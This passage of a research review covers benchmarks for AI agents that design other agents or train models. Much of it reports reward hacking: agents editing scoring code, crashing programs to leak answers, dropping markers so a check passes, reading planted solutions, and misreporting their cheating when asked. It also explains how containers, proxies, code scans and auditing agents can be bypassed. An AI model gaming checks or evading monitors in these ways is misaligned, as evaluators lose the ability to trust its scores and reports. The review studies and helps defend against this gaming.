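In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) report a much higher rate for one kind of gaming. Their agents improve a machine-learning program in a workspace that also contains the scoring code. The agents changed that code in half of all runs without being told to, but never tried to read the test data during training. When Atinafu and Cohen computed the score with a clean copy of the code outside the workspace, no attempt succeeded.

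The figure of one half is weak evidence of how often capable designers would game the score. It comes from two small models, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and a Qwen model (7 billion), and any edit to the scoring script counted as an attempt, whatever its purpose. Both models had the same rate. Each model's rate pools equal numbers of runs from two versions of the agent, so one version may have edited the script every time and the other never.

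### Cheating in other kinds of work

Models also cheat on tasks other than designing agents. Britain's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks with clear rules and an intended route to the solution. All five tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, which gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When asked about it afterwards, the models called their conduct wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. An evaluator who relied on the models' own accounts would therefore have missed many of the violations.

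### One model, several rates

Several designers took part in more than one of these tests, and their results differ widely:

| Designer | Meta-Agent Challenge | PostTrainBench | BaitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 15 runs | 12 of 84 runs | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | At least 1 of 15 runs | None | 62% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 of 9 runs | Violations on four benchmarks | 21% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | At least 3 of 15 runs | One substantive flag | Not tested |

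Even the ranking of the models differs between the two benchmarks. Opus 4.6 appears to game the score less than Gemini 3.1 Pro in the Meta-Agent Challenge but much more in PostTrainBench.

Much of the variation in gaming rates comes from how much opportunity each benchmark gives the meta-agent to cheat. The Meta-Agent Challenge keeps its answers in a container that the meta-agent can't read, PostTrainBench leaves it free to find test data on the web, and BaitBench supplies a shortcut with the task. A meta-agent may therefore have a low gaming rate only because the test was secure.

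The tests also differ in what they count as gaming. Thaman's classifier treats opening a file of grading information as an exploit even if the agent solves the task correctly, while the judges for BaitBench did not count forbidden use of the test labels if it left no trace in the submitted program. The length of a run matters too, since a designer in PostTrainBench has up to ten hours to break a rule and an agent in Thaman's tasks has 15 minutes.

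All these rates count only the cheating that evaluators detected, so a designer that hides its cheating well will look honest. Comparisons within a single test avoid most of the other problems because the tasks and definitions stay the same. Thaman's finding that a more secure workspace removed most of the exploits is therefore more useful to other evaluators than the starting rate of 6.5%.

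## Which controls stop gaming, and what do they miss?

Thaman's more secure workspace combined several controls, so its success doesn't show what each one contributed. Each control on its own blocks one way of getting an undeserved score and leaves others open.

### Keeping the answers away from the designer

The most basic control is to put the designer and the grader in separate containers, which are isolated environments with their own files. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, one container gives the designer a Linux workspace and a helper for calling the runtime model. The second holds the questions and answers for the development and held-out sets, runs the submitted programs and grades them. The designer can reach the second container only by sending requests to the evaluation service, so it can't open the answer files or edit the grader.

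Answers can still leak through the service's replies. GPT-5.3-Codex crashed its programs on purpose to read the error messages. The service passed each submitted program a list of question records, which evidently still contained the answers while Lu and colleagues were building the benchmark. Each crash copied one record into the error message the service returned, so GPT-5.3-Codex could read the answers without opening a file in the other container. Removing the answers from the records before any submitted code runs would close this route. Replacing the error details with a generic notice would also work, but it would make honest debugging harder.

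The designer's program runs in the evaluation container, which also holds the answers. Lu and colleagues instruct their auditing agent to look for programs that read restricted folders there, which suggests that the barrier is stronger against the designer than against the code it submits.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, found a simpler mistake in AutoLab, a benchmark that includes optimisation and machine-learning tasks. One task is to train the smallest possible neural network that can judge positions in a simple board game. The set-up copies the held-out labels into the agent's workspace, so a program with no neural network could get full marks by looking them up. Shao and colleagues found no evidence that the agent they examined had done this.

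The Meta-Agent Challenge also protects its held-out set with a secret key. The evaluation service scores a program on held-out cases only if the request includes this key. The script containing the key is added to the designer's container after development time runs out, so no earlier request can produce a held-out score.

The key restricts access to the service, but some of the data is available elsewhere. The AIME problems of 2024 and 2025 are on the public web, and only a written rule stops the designer from downloading them. The script also runs in the designer's container, so a process the designer left running there might be able to read the key when the script arrives. Evaluators could prevent this by stopping all the designer's processes first, or by running the script somewhere else.

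The marks that the service returns during development can also reveal the answers. A designer could submit a program that answers 0 to every AIME problem, then one that answers 1, and so on up to 999. After at most 1,000 submissions, it would have all 60 answers, and the submissions would be quick because none of the programs calls a model. For the multiple-choice science questions, it would need only as many submissions as there are answer letters. Lu and colleagues recognise this danger for AIME. They restrict which parts of the service the designer can call, and their auditor looks for systematic guessing. The held-out score would still be valid after this attack, because it comes from different questions.

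Feedback is more dangerous when it comes from the cases that decide the score. Shao and colleagues describe an example from EdgeBench, another agent benchmark, in which an agent was told the size of its error on each case and used this to reconstruct the hidden target values over more than 400 submissions. The shortcut was worth 0.835 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Metering the model calls

In the Meta-Agent Challenge, calls to the runtime model go through a proxy in the evaluation container. The proxy enforces the quota and logs each call, and it could also catch requests for a stronger model from the same provider.

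A proxy meters only the calls that pass through it, so a program could bypass it by using an access key found elsewhere or by running a small model locally. To catch this, Lu and colleagues scan the Python files in the workspace for forbidden packages and connections to forbidden addresses.

Such a scan finds only what its developers thought to look for. A program that assembles an address while it runs, or that downloads a script in another language, could get past it. In another EdgeBench case, an agent got around an anti-cheating check by moving the forbidden code into a part of the program that the check skipped.

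Blocking all network traffic except calls to the proxy would be more reliable than searching the code. But the designer could then install extra software packages, as the Meta-Agent Challenge allows, only if the evaluators supplied local copies.

### Fixing what gets scored

Freezing, as in AgentSWE, prevents changes between development and the final test. A common check is to compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of a file changes.

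Freezing preserves whatever the designer delivered, including hard-coded answers and untested edits. It also covers only what was delivered, so an agent that fetches its instructions from a web page can behave differently later even though its files haven't changed.

For the reruns in AI4AI-Bench, Chi and colleagues use a fresh container and carry over only the source code, without any trained weights, saved results or notes. This also prevents the designer from submitting a model that somebody else trained, or one that it trained on leaked data during development.

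Source code can still contain or download data. If the fresh container had internet access, the code could download a finished model, so a rerun also needs network restrictions. Reruns are also expensive and can expose ordinary failures. In 11 of 290 attempts, the designer's complete code started its rerun but produced no model that Chi and colleagues could score.

The grader needs as much protection as the delivery. Atinafu and Cohen tested this with a scripted attacker that always tried both to change the scoring code and to read the test data during training. They ran it under four arrangements:

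- With no protection, both attacks succeeded every time.
- With a clean copy of the scoring code outside the workspace, tampering had no effect on the score, but the attacker could still read the test data.
- With the test data blocked during training, the attacker could still tamper with the score.
- With both protections, both attacks failed in all 240 runs.

Scoring with the clean copy made runs by ordinary agents about 25% to 31% slower. With the full protection, runs by a control agent that changed nothing were only about 2% slower.

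### When the agent produces the evidence

Hiding the grader doesn't prevent gaming if the agent controls the evidence the grader examines. Zhang and colleagues encountered this problem when they had the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite its own code to stop its model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from inventing command results. In very long conversations, the model sometimes wrote out a command and its result as ordinary text without running anything. In one log, it reported that six tests of a database tool had passed, although none had run.

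One control detected invented tool calls using special markers, which the agent's code wrote to the log whenever a tool really ran. A model that imitated earlier tool calls would tend to copy the markers too, so a marker in the model's own text showed that it had invented a call.

Each version of the agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn one point if the log contained no invented tool calls, and a second if the model had also actually used tools every time it was called. The final score was the average across the tasks, so the maximum was 2.0.

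The system ran for 150 rounds. Version 96 scored 1.67 without gaming the evaluation. Its ancestors first improved the records of tool calls, and later changes removed invented calls from the model's text.

Version 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications to the starting agent, but it hadn't solved the problem. It had stopped writing the markers that the checker searched for in the model's text, although its instructions said not to change them. When the checker found no markers, it gave full marks, whether or not the model was still inventing results. The edit looks like routine tidying, with a comment about replacing text markers with a structured format. It is unclear from the code whether the agent intended to defeat the check.

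Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agent while it rewrote itself. They report that this kind of gaming was more frequent when the functions were visible, but they give no rates, so it's unclear how much hiding them helped. The agent could still edit the code that wrote the markers. A separate program that recorded every tool call would have prevented the agent from altering the evidence, much as the proxy in the Meta-Agent Challenge does for model calls.

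Zhang and colleagues could later trace the perfect score to the missing markers because the archive links each version to the edit that produced it.

### Traps, warnings and file logs

Some checks can detect gaming without a person or model interpreting what the agent did. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes how to plant a shortcut in a task and automatically record whether an agent takes it.

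*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applies this method to 89 command-line tasks. It adds a folder named "admin" to each workspace, containing the reference solution and the tests, and file watchers record any attempt to read or change these files.

They also used the traps to test whether written warnings work. Five agents attempted every task under five conditions. One condition had no warning. In each of the others, the instructions either told the agent to avoid unintended ways of solving the task, warned it that information might have leaked, banned it from opening solution or test files, or banned it from reading the "admin" folder.

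| Model | No warning | General warning | Warning of a leak | Ban on solution and test files | Ban on the named folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

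*Share of completed runs in which the agent accessed the planted files.*

With Gemini 3.1 Pro excluded, the general warning cut the overall rate from 33% to 18%, and the warning of a leak cut it to 4%. The specific bans almost eliminated the behaviour. However, evaluators can write a specific ban only for a shortcut they know about, and removing that shortcut is usually better. Roth and colleagues therefore treat the general warning as the most realistic condition.

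Gemini 3.1 Pro used the reference solution left as bait in more than half of its runs under each of the two vaguer warnings. Its rate was higher with the general warning than with no warning, but that difference could be chance. In one of those runs, it considered whether using the solution was an exploit and decided that it was valid problem-solving. Under the strictest ban, GLM-5.2 ran the scripts in the folder, then reasoned that the instructions prohibited only reading them.

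The rates without a warning are harder to interpret because an agent that opened the files had not clearly broken a rule. Roth and colleagues say that a note in the folder indicates that agents should not explore it, but the text they print only explains what the files are for. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it.

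The instructions in the Meta-Agent Challenge ban specific actions and warn designers that any violation will lead to immediate disqualification. Lu and colleagues kept the flagged runs in the averages, so they did not enforce this rule.

Traps detect only the shortcuts that somebody planted. If an agent finds another one, its run counts as clean, so Roth and colleagues describe their rates as a lower bound. The ranking of models may not apply to other kinds of cheating. Roth and colleagues ran four of the models on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the written task and an agent can pass only by cheating. GLM-5.2 cheated least often there, although it had opened the planted files the most often of the four.

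Atinafu and Cohen use three kinds of automatic evidence. A log records which files the program opens during training and marks those that contain test data. A hash shows whether the scoring code has changed. Finally, they compare the reported score with one computed by trusted code.

A difference between the two scores doesn't count as cheating on its own. It occurred in 11 of 240 unprotected runs by the control agent that changed nothing, and Atinafu and Cohen classified these runs as inconclusive. Their detectors never flagged this agent for cheating, but it is an easy test because it changes nothing, whereas an honest designer that fixed a bug in the scoring script would change the script's hash.

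The file log can also miss a file that the program opens through a separate process, which weakens the finding that ordinary agents in this study never tried to read the test data. An operating-system file watcher, like the one Roth and colleagues use, can detect such reads, but only for the files it monitors.

### How reliable is the auditing agent?

File logs and traps won't detect copied answers or a borrowed access key in a submitted program. To find these, Lu and colleagues use an auditing agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.6 and looks for eight kinds of violation. These include hard-coded answers, calls to other models, systematic guessing and a score that seems too high for such simple code. One critical finding or several serious ones should produce the verdict "cheating", and weaker evidence the verdict "suspicious".

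Lu and colleagues tested the auditor on the eight runs in which they had withheld the access key. It agreed with a human reviewer on all eight, seven of which contained violations.

Seven violations and one honest run make a very small test. An auditor that missed one violation in five would still catch all seven about 21% of the time, and an auditor that wrongly accused half of all honest designers would have an even chance of clearing the one honest run. The violations also arose in an artificial situation, and they may have been easier to spot than, say, a few development answers buried in a long prompt.

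False alarms are probably a smaller problem than missed violations. The auditor flagged five of the 117 ordinary runs, so it wrongly flagged at most about 4% of them. The number of violations it missed is unknown, because Lu and colleagues report no human check of the other 112 runs.

The auditor may also be lenient towards models from its own family. It flagged none of the 30 runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, while at least four of its five flags went to GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But it also flagged none of the 45 runs by open-weight models, which favouritism towards Claude wouldn't explain. All 75 of these runs used Claude Code, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro used other tools, so the pattern could reflect the tools or the logs they produce. It could also reflect real differences in conduct. Auditing the same runs with another company's model would help separate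 these explanations.

Lu and colleagues credit the separate containers, the secret key and the proxy with stopping every exploit, but that can only be true of the cheating the auditor found. If the auditor missed a successful exploit, the run would appear to have produced an unusually good design. The barrier between the containers also failed at least once, when development answers leaked before the benchmark was finished.

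*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) tested a judge model on many more cases than the Meta-Agent Challenge did. Three models tried to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks, and the judge classified 75% of the 4,848 successful attempts as hacks. A manual check of the first 49 tasks with a confirmed hack found no false alarms. But because the agents had been told to cheat, the judge had relatively few honest successes to misjudge. The check also did not cover hacks that the judge had missed.

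Shao and colleagues measured both kinds of error for a judge running GPT-5.5. They labelled 53 runs by hand on Frontier Science, a benchmark of research questions whose answers agents can sometimes find in published papers. The judge caught 29 of the 38 runs that had copied from the source paper and missed nine. It also wrongly flagged two of the 12 honest runs. (The other three used no tools and fell outside the test.)

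These error rates may not apply to the Meta-Agent Challenge, because copying from a paper may be harder to recognise than a call to a forbidden model. But the same judge had matched all 21 human labels on another benchmark, so a judge can agree perfectly with humans on a small sample and still miss a quarter of the violations elsewhere.

### Why shortcuts keep appearing

Shao and colleagues give several reasons why new benchmarks repeat old mistakes. An agent that tries to maximise a score will use any method that raises it, including ones the evaluator didn't intend. Realistic tasks also need files, tools and feedback, and each can expose an answer. The running environment often reveals more than the written instructions suggest, as the error messages in the Meta-Agent Challenge did.

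Stronger agents can find shortcuts that weaker ones missed, so a test that was once sound can become unreliable. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Roth and colleagues cite this incident as evidence that models can hack their own evaluation environments. Shao and colleagues recommend repeating the audit whenever the task, agent, scaffold or grader changes.

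A review of AutoLab found shortcuts in 24 of its 36 tasks. In 19 of these, the agent could either read data that was meant to be hidden or exploit a weakness in the grading process. These figures count available shortcuts, whether or not an agent used them. In one task, the expected results were in a readable file, but the agent wrote a genuine program without using them.

Some shortcuts would be hard for any auditor to recognise because the code looks normal. In one of several examples that Shao and colleagues constructed to test their method, the grader ran a program a few times to warm it up and then measured its speed on the same inputs. The agent's program saved its results during the warm-up and looked them up during the measurement, which took about 0.009 milliseconds. Saving results is ordinary programming practice, so an auditor would have to know how the grader measured speed to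 see the problem.

In another example, the agent had to work out which variables in a dataset caused which others. The dataset listed every cause before its effects, and an agent that assumed this order raised its score from 0.018 to 0.639 without having to infer any causal direction from the data.

Neither program broke a written rule, and a ban on saving results or making assumptions about the data would also rule out honest work. The better remedy is to change the test by using new inputs for the timed runs and shuffling the variables.

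## How good are the agents that current meta-agents build?

Most agents that current meta-agents build score below an existing baseline agent. In the Meta-Agent Challenge (Lu et al.), the built agents' average held-out score beat the baseline's average in only five of the 39 combinations of designer and domain.

| Designer | Domain | Built agents | Baseline | Lead in held-out cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
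| Claude Opus 4.7 | Command-line work | 39.3% | 32.6% | 6 of 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Competition mathematics | 78.3% | 73.3% | 3 of 60 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Command-line work | 34.5% | 32.6% | 1.7 of 89 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Competition mathematics | 74.4% | 73.3% | 0.7 of 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Competitive programming | 55.7% | 55.5% | 0.7 of 323 |

Opus 4.6's two wins are each by less than one question, so they are effectively ties. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's lead is also small, and one of its three agents did no better than the baseline's worst run.

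Opus 4.7's result is the clearest win. The weakest of the three agents it built solved 32 tasks, while the best of three runs of the baseline, the human-engineered agent Terminus-2, solved 31. Sonnet 4.6's three mathematics agents also beat every baseline run, solving 46, 47 and 48 problems against 42, 45 and 45. But the mathematics baseline is probably a minimal program with a standard prompt, so beating it means much less.

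Neither win is conclusive. There were 39 comparisons, and even if the built agents and the baseline were equally good, all three of the built agents' results would beat all three of the baseline's by chance one time in 20.

The count of five also depends on the baseline. In software repair and command-line work, the baseline is Terminus-2, the stronger of the two human-engineered agents. If it had been the other agent, OpenHands, designers would have won four of the 18 comparisons in those domains instead of two. In software repair, for instance, Opus 4.7's agents averaged 60.9%, above OpenHands (54.4%) but below Terminus-2 (63.7%).

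Two of the 39 results should be set aside. The mathematics scores for MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5 can't be right as printed, because no whole number of correct answers out of 60 gives 29.8% or 24.7%. All six scores are possible on a test of 198 questions, the size of the science set, so they may belong to another domain.

### The same designer, three different agents

The averages hide how much the agents from one designer differ.

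| Designer and domain | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, science | 56.5% | 58.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software repair | 60.0% | 51.2% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.4, software repair | 16.8% | 50.0% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 48.9% | 8.4% | 32.8% |
| Terminus-2 (baseline), software repair | 61.6% | 62.4% | 67.2% |

In 13 of the 39 combinations, the standard deviation across the three runs was more than 10 points, compared with at most 5.3 points for any baseline. A baseline's three runs repeat the same program, so they differ only because the runtime model's answers vary. A designer writes a new program for each run, so most of the extra spread must come from differences between the programs. Software repair was the least predictable domain, accounting for six of the 13 combinations.

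Three runs each are too few to rank designers whose results vary widely. In software repair, Opus 4.6 averaged 44.3% and GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 29.3%. Each had a standard deviation of about 20 points, so the 15-point lead has a standard error of about 16 points.

The spread matters less to someone who only wants a good agent, because they could have three built, test each on spare cases and keep the best. GPT-5.4's agents averaged 24.5% in software repair, but one of them solved half of the bugs.

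### What the better designs had in common

Lu and colleagues read the best programs and found them simpler than much of the research literature would suggest. The top agents for mathematics, science and programming sampled many answers in parallel and took a majority vote. None used an elaborate search over partial solutions or a planner that assigns work to other agents.

Voting helps when a model's mistakes are scattered. Suppose Qwen3-8B finds the right answer to an AIME problem in four of ten attempts, and its six wrong attempts give five different numbers. The right answer is then the most common one, even though most attempts failed. Voting doesn't help if the attempts all share one mistake, so the better programs also varied the prompt. Some had the model write and run code and adjusted the number of samples to the time left.

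The best agents for software repair and command-line work were short loops with a few tools and a check before finishing. Opus 4.7's best repair agent, which solved 65.2% of the held-out bugs, works like this:

1. It picks out the names of functions and classes in the bug report and searches the code for them, so that the runtime model sees relevant passages from its first call.
2. The model searches, reads and edits files in a loop. The program refuses any edit to a test file.
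3. When the model announces that it has finished, the program checks that something has changed and that the edited code has no syntax errors. If there is a problem, the model has to continue.

Its best command-line agent, which scored 42.7%, has a less strict check. The program asks the model once to confirm that it has met every requirement, then accepts the model's next answer to avoid endless checking. It also encodes each file before writing it, so that the command line can't garble special characters, and drops older messages once a conversation exceeds 240 messages.

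That agent also turns on the extended thinking mode of its runtime model, Claude Haiku 4.5. If Terminus-2 ran without this mode, some of Opus 4.7's lead comes from a model setting rather than the scaffold.

We don't know which of these features raised the score, because they were identified by reading the winning programs. A proper test would remove one feature at a time and rerun the agent.

### How the weaker designers failed

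Some weak designers wrote a minimal program and stopped. Others committed early to an approach that could never score well, then used their remaining attempts to fix small technical faults instead of trying a different one.

Poor handling of time caused the worst failures. Several of the built agents scored zero because they hadn't saved any answers when time ran out. The meta-agents also rarely checked how much time they had left, and many of their sessions ended abruptly.

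Opus 4.6 built better agents than GPT-5.3-Codex in every domain, even though it used up its development time in 13 of 15 runs and GPT-5.3-Codex did so in at most one of 15. Running out of time does little harm if the designer already has a working version in the workspace, because the verifier tests whatever file is there when time runs out.

Designers that waited longer between evaluation calls tended to score higher. Lu and colleagues found this by comparing six measurements from each run's log with the final score, after subtracting the domain average. Longer runs also tended to score higher, while the other four measurements, such as the time before the first call, were poor predictors of the score.

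They read this as a sign that good designers think longer and test sparingly. Slower testing may explain at least part of it. The evaluation service runs one program at a time, and a program that samples each problem 30 times takes much longer to test than one that samples it once. Better programs would then produce longer gaps even if the designer did no extra thinking. The analysis also pools strong and weak designers, so the longer gaps may come from the stronger models. Comparing runs by the same designer would remove that second problem.

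Meta-agents that spend more time and turns don't always build better agents. In command-line work, Opus 4.7 took 46% less time and 23% fewer turns than Opus 4.6, and the agents it built scored 13 points higher.

### Building what a customer asked for

In AgentSWE, where the designer starts from a written request, scores were lower still. Wang and colleagues ran five designers in the Codex scaffold:

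| Designer | Creation | Editing | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.7 | 23.9 | 4.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.8 | 31.6 | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.1 | 31.6 | −4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.1 | 14.0 | −7.1% |
| Qwen3.6 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.9% |

*Creation and editing show the average held-out grade out of 100. Optimisation shows the average share of the remaining gap that the designer closed.*

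A score of 19.1 means the agents satisfied little of the request, but the main comparison includes no human builder, so it doesn't show how far they fall short of a professional's work.

Even the highest average creation scores depend on one or two successes. Across the 50 creation runs, the median score was 3.4, and only three runs scored above 50. Twenty scored zero, many because the agent crashed or timed out. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 60.0 for an agent that repairs bugs, and without that task its average drops from 19.1 to 14.6. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 66.7 for an agent that proves theorems, and without that task its average drops from 13.7 to 7.8.

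The third success was also in theorem proving, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 63.0. In theorem proving and code repair, the built agent can check its work as it goes by running a proof checker or the repaired code. That may explain why these tasks went better than, say, writing a research report. Self-checking did not guarantee success, since GPT-5.5 scored zero on both.

In editing, the average scores depend on both how good a model's changes are and whether it submits them. Qwen3.6 submitted nothing on any of the ten tasks, typically ending its session just after announcing a plan. DeepSeek-V4-Flash submitted on only four tasks, and on most of the others it worked until its budget ran out. On those four tasks it averaged 35.0, about the same as DeepSeek-V4-Pro (34.9) and slightly better than GPT-5.5 (32.9). A scaffold that forced DeepSeek-V4-Flash to submit regularly might close much of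 its gap to the leaders.

Optimisation raised the starting agent's score in 13 of 25 runs, lowered it in nine and left it level in three. When Wang and colleagues compared results case by case, only five runs differed clearly from their starting agent. Three did better, all on the web-search benchmark BrowseComp, and two did worse, on τ³ and PinchBench.

A single result can also strongly affect a designer's average here. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored −50% on τ³, the customer-service benchmark, and averaged +3.6% on the other four benchmarks.

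### Would another scaffold or a better brief help?

The designers' low scores could be partly Codex's fault. Wang and colleagues put some of the models in other scaffolds and repeated a few tasks, including the agent that translates scientific PDFs:

| Designer | Codex | OpenCode | Pi | Claude Code | DeepSeek Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.3 | 26.7 | 18.3 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.8 | 42.8 | 0.0 | – | – |
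| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25.3 | – | – | 15.3 | 20.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 26.0 | – | – | 5.8 | 30.5 |

The differences between scaffolds look large, but no scaffold was best for every model. OpenCode nearly doubled GPT-5.5's score on this task, but GPT-5.5 scored zero with OpenCode when it had to build an agent that operates a desktop.

Each figure also comes from a single build, and scores vary about as much between repeated builds as between these scaffolds. Wang and colleagues repeated eight tasks. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol's three attempts at adding a feature to DeepTutor, a tutoring product, scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's three bug-repair agents scored 0, 33.3 and 56.8.

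The averages from these repeated builds remain low. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged 33.5 on the three creation tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 23.1. Both averaged 29.3 on editing. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was also the runtime model and the judge in this experiment, which may have favoured the agents it built.

The optimisation result changed in the repeats. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 14.9% on PinchBench in the main comparison but gained an average of 19.4% over three repeat builds. The repeats used a different runtime model, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But PinchBench scores are so noisy that the original loss wasn't strong evidence that the designer makes such agents worse.

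A more detailed brief didn't help. Wang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash a design that listed the components and how to connect them. The PDF agents it built scored 40.4 on average with the design and 39.2 without it. Its agents for turning documents into slides dropped from 29.6 to 7.4. So the designer's difficulty was probably not a lack of ideas about architecture, at least on these two tasks.

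### When the designer trains a model

Claude Opus 4.6, the best designer in PostTrainBench at publication, scored 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models without further training and 51.1% for the versions that the models' own developers trained. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 21.6% and GPT-5.2 scored 21.4%. The standard deviation across runs was 1 to 2.5 points, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

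Much of the apparent gain over the base models comes from teaching them to answer in the right format. When Rank and colleagues added a few worked examples to the base models' prompt, without any training, the average rose to 18.1%. Opus 4.6's ten hours of training therefore raised the average about five points more than the examples did.

All of that advantage came from BFCL, the function-calling benchmark, where the models Opus 4.6 trained scored 75.9% and the prompted base models scored 1.7%. After weighting, this difference adds 5.5 points to the overall score. On the other six benchmarks combined, the trained models were half a point behind the prompted ones. That result slightly understates the trained models' performance, because flagged runs receive the untrained model's score, and most of Opus 4.6's flags were on one of those six, HumanEval.

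Designers sometimes beat the official versions on a single benchmark:

- On BFCL, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89%, and Google's own version scored 67%.
- Also on BFCL, a designer trained SmolLM3-3B to 91%, against 84% for the official version.
- On GPQA, a designer trained Gemma-3-4B to 33%, against 31%. The test has 448 questions, so this could easily be luck.

The BFCL wins over Google's model are large, but that model also has to chat, write and reason in many languages, while the designer had to improve only one skill. GPT-5.1 Codex Max sometimes trained on BFCL's test data, so the reliability of its win depends on how well the judge caught such runs.

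The designers used conventional methods. All of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples, and they spent their time adjusting the data and settings. Only Claude models added reinforcement learning, always as a second stage. Many designers stopped after two or three of the ten hours they were allowed.

Chi and colleagues tested newer designers in AI4AI-Bench. The designers' 290 attempts averaged 0.166 on a scale where the original training code scores 0.1.

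| Designer | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.250 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.191 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.174 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.145 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.135 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.117 |

These numbers look worse than they are, because a score of 1 is unattainable on several tasks. A model with 1.5 billion parameters would have to solve every AIME problem, for example, or a language model would have to predict every word of a text with certainty. Comparing the results with the original code is more informative. In 124 of the 290 attempts (43%), the designer made the code worse or delivered nothing usable.

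The successes were concentrated in a few tasks. No configuration scored above 0.13 in supervised fine-tuning, distillation or graph diffusion. But five configurations got a perfect score in training an agent to play a puzzle game, and three of those were Opus 5 configurations. Without that task, Opus 5's average is about 0.205.

Chi and colleagues had a language model classify what each submission changed. Of 263 submissions with a recognisable change, 141 altered only how the training was run, such as its length, its settings or which saved version to keep. The other 122 changed how the model learns, for example with a different objective or new training signals. Submissions that changed how the model learns averaged 0.226, against 0.126 for those that altered only the training run.

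Stronger designers change the learning method more often, so changing it may not have caused the higher scores. As a designer's reasoning effort went from the lowest setting to the highest, the share of submissions that changed the learning method also rose, from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

### What the scores say about recursive self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves the means of producing its successor, and the better successor then does the same. Lu and colleagues offer the Meta-Agent Challenge as a "concrete, actionable proxy" for this process.

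An AI system that improves its successors without human help has to come up with a design, implement it, test it, work out why it failed and try again. The Meta-Agent Challenge requires all of these steps in one session and tests the result on unseen cases. A model and scaffold that can't beat a minimal program under these conditions are unlikely to be able to run an AI laboratory's research alone.

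A high score would tell us much less, because the test covers only one round of design. The built agent solves mathematics problems or repairs code, and never designs another agent. What matters for recursive self-improvement is whether the gains compound. Suppose the first round improves a designer's ability by an amount $g$, and each later round adds $r$ times as much as the one before. The total after many rounds is

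$$g + rg + r^2 g + \dots = \frac{g}{1-r} \quad \text{if } r < 1.$$

If $r$ is 0.5, the designer's total gain never exceeds $2g$, however many rounds it runs, but if $r$ is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. $r$ can't be measured from a single round, and the Meta-Agent Challenge doesn't measure $g$ either, because it never tests whether the built agent is a better designer. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran a loop of this kind, but with a fixed model and a search procedure that the agents couldn't change.

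The fixed runtime model also limits how good the agents can be. In three of the five domains, a designer such as Opus 4.6 writes a scaffold for Qwen3-8B, a far weaker model, so even an excellent result leaves an agent that couldn't do the designer's job. AgentSWE comes closer to testing for that ability when GPT-5.6 Sol designs creation agents that also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 13.7 in that setting.

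The test questions are also public. If Qwen3-8B's training data included the 2024 AIME problems, the built agent and the baseline both score higher, so the comparison between them may still be valid. The designer's training is a bigger worry. People have published many scaffolds for AIME and SWE-bench, and majority voting and short tool loops are well known, so a designer can do well by reproducing them. That is useful to a customer, but recursive self-improvement would eventually require designs that nobody has published.

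Opus 4.7's agents did better than Opus 4.6's in both domains where Lu and colleagues tested the two models. This is limited evidence of a trend, because there were only three runs each and the software repair results varied widely. The improvement also came from swapping in a newer model, not from anything Opus 4.6 built in the test.

On PostTrainBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, Opus 4.5 scored 17.1% two months later, and Opus 4.6 later scored 23.2%. Rank and colleagues infer that the gap to the official models may close faster than expected. They also expect reaching about 30% to be relatively easy, because teaching a base model to follow instructions and format its answers would be enough. The remaining 20 points would probably need more advanced training methods, so the pace of improvement up to 30% is a poor guide to how fast scores will rise after that.

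Chi and colleagues argue most directly for a link to recursive self-improvement. A better training algorithm benefits every later training run, including the one that produces the next designer agent, so the gains might compound if agents could find such algorithms.

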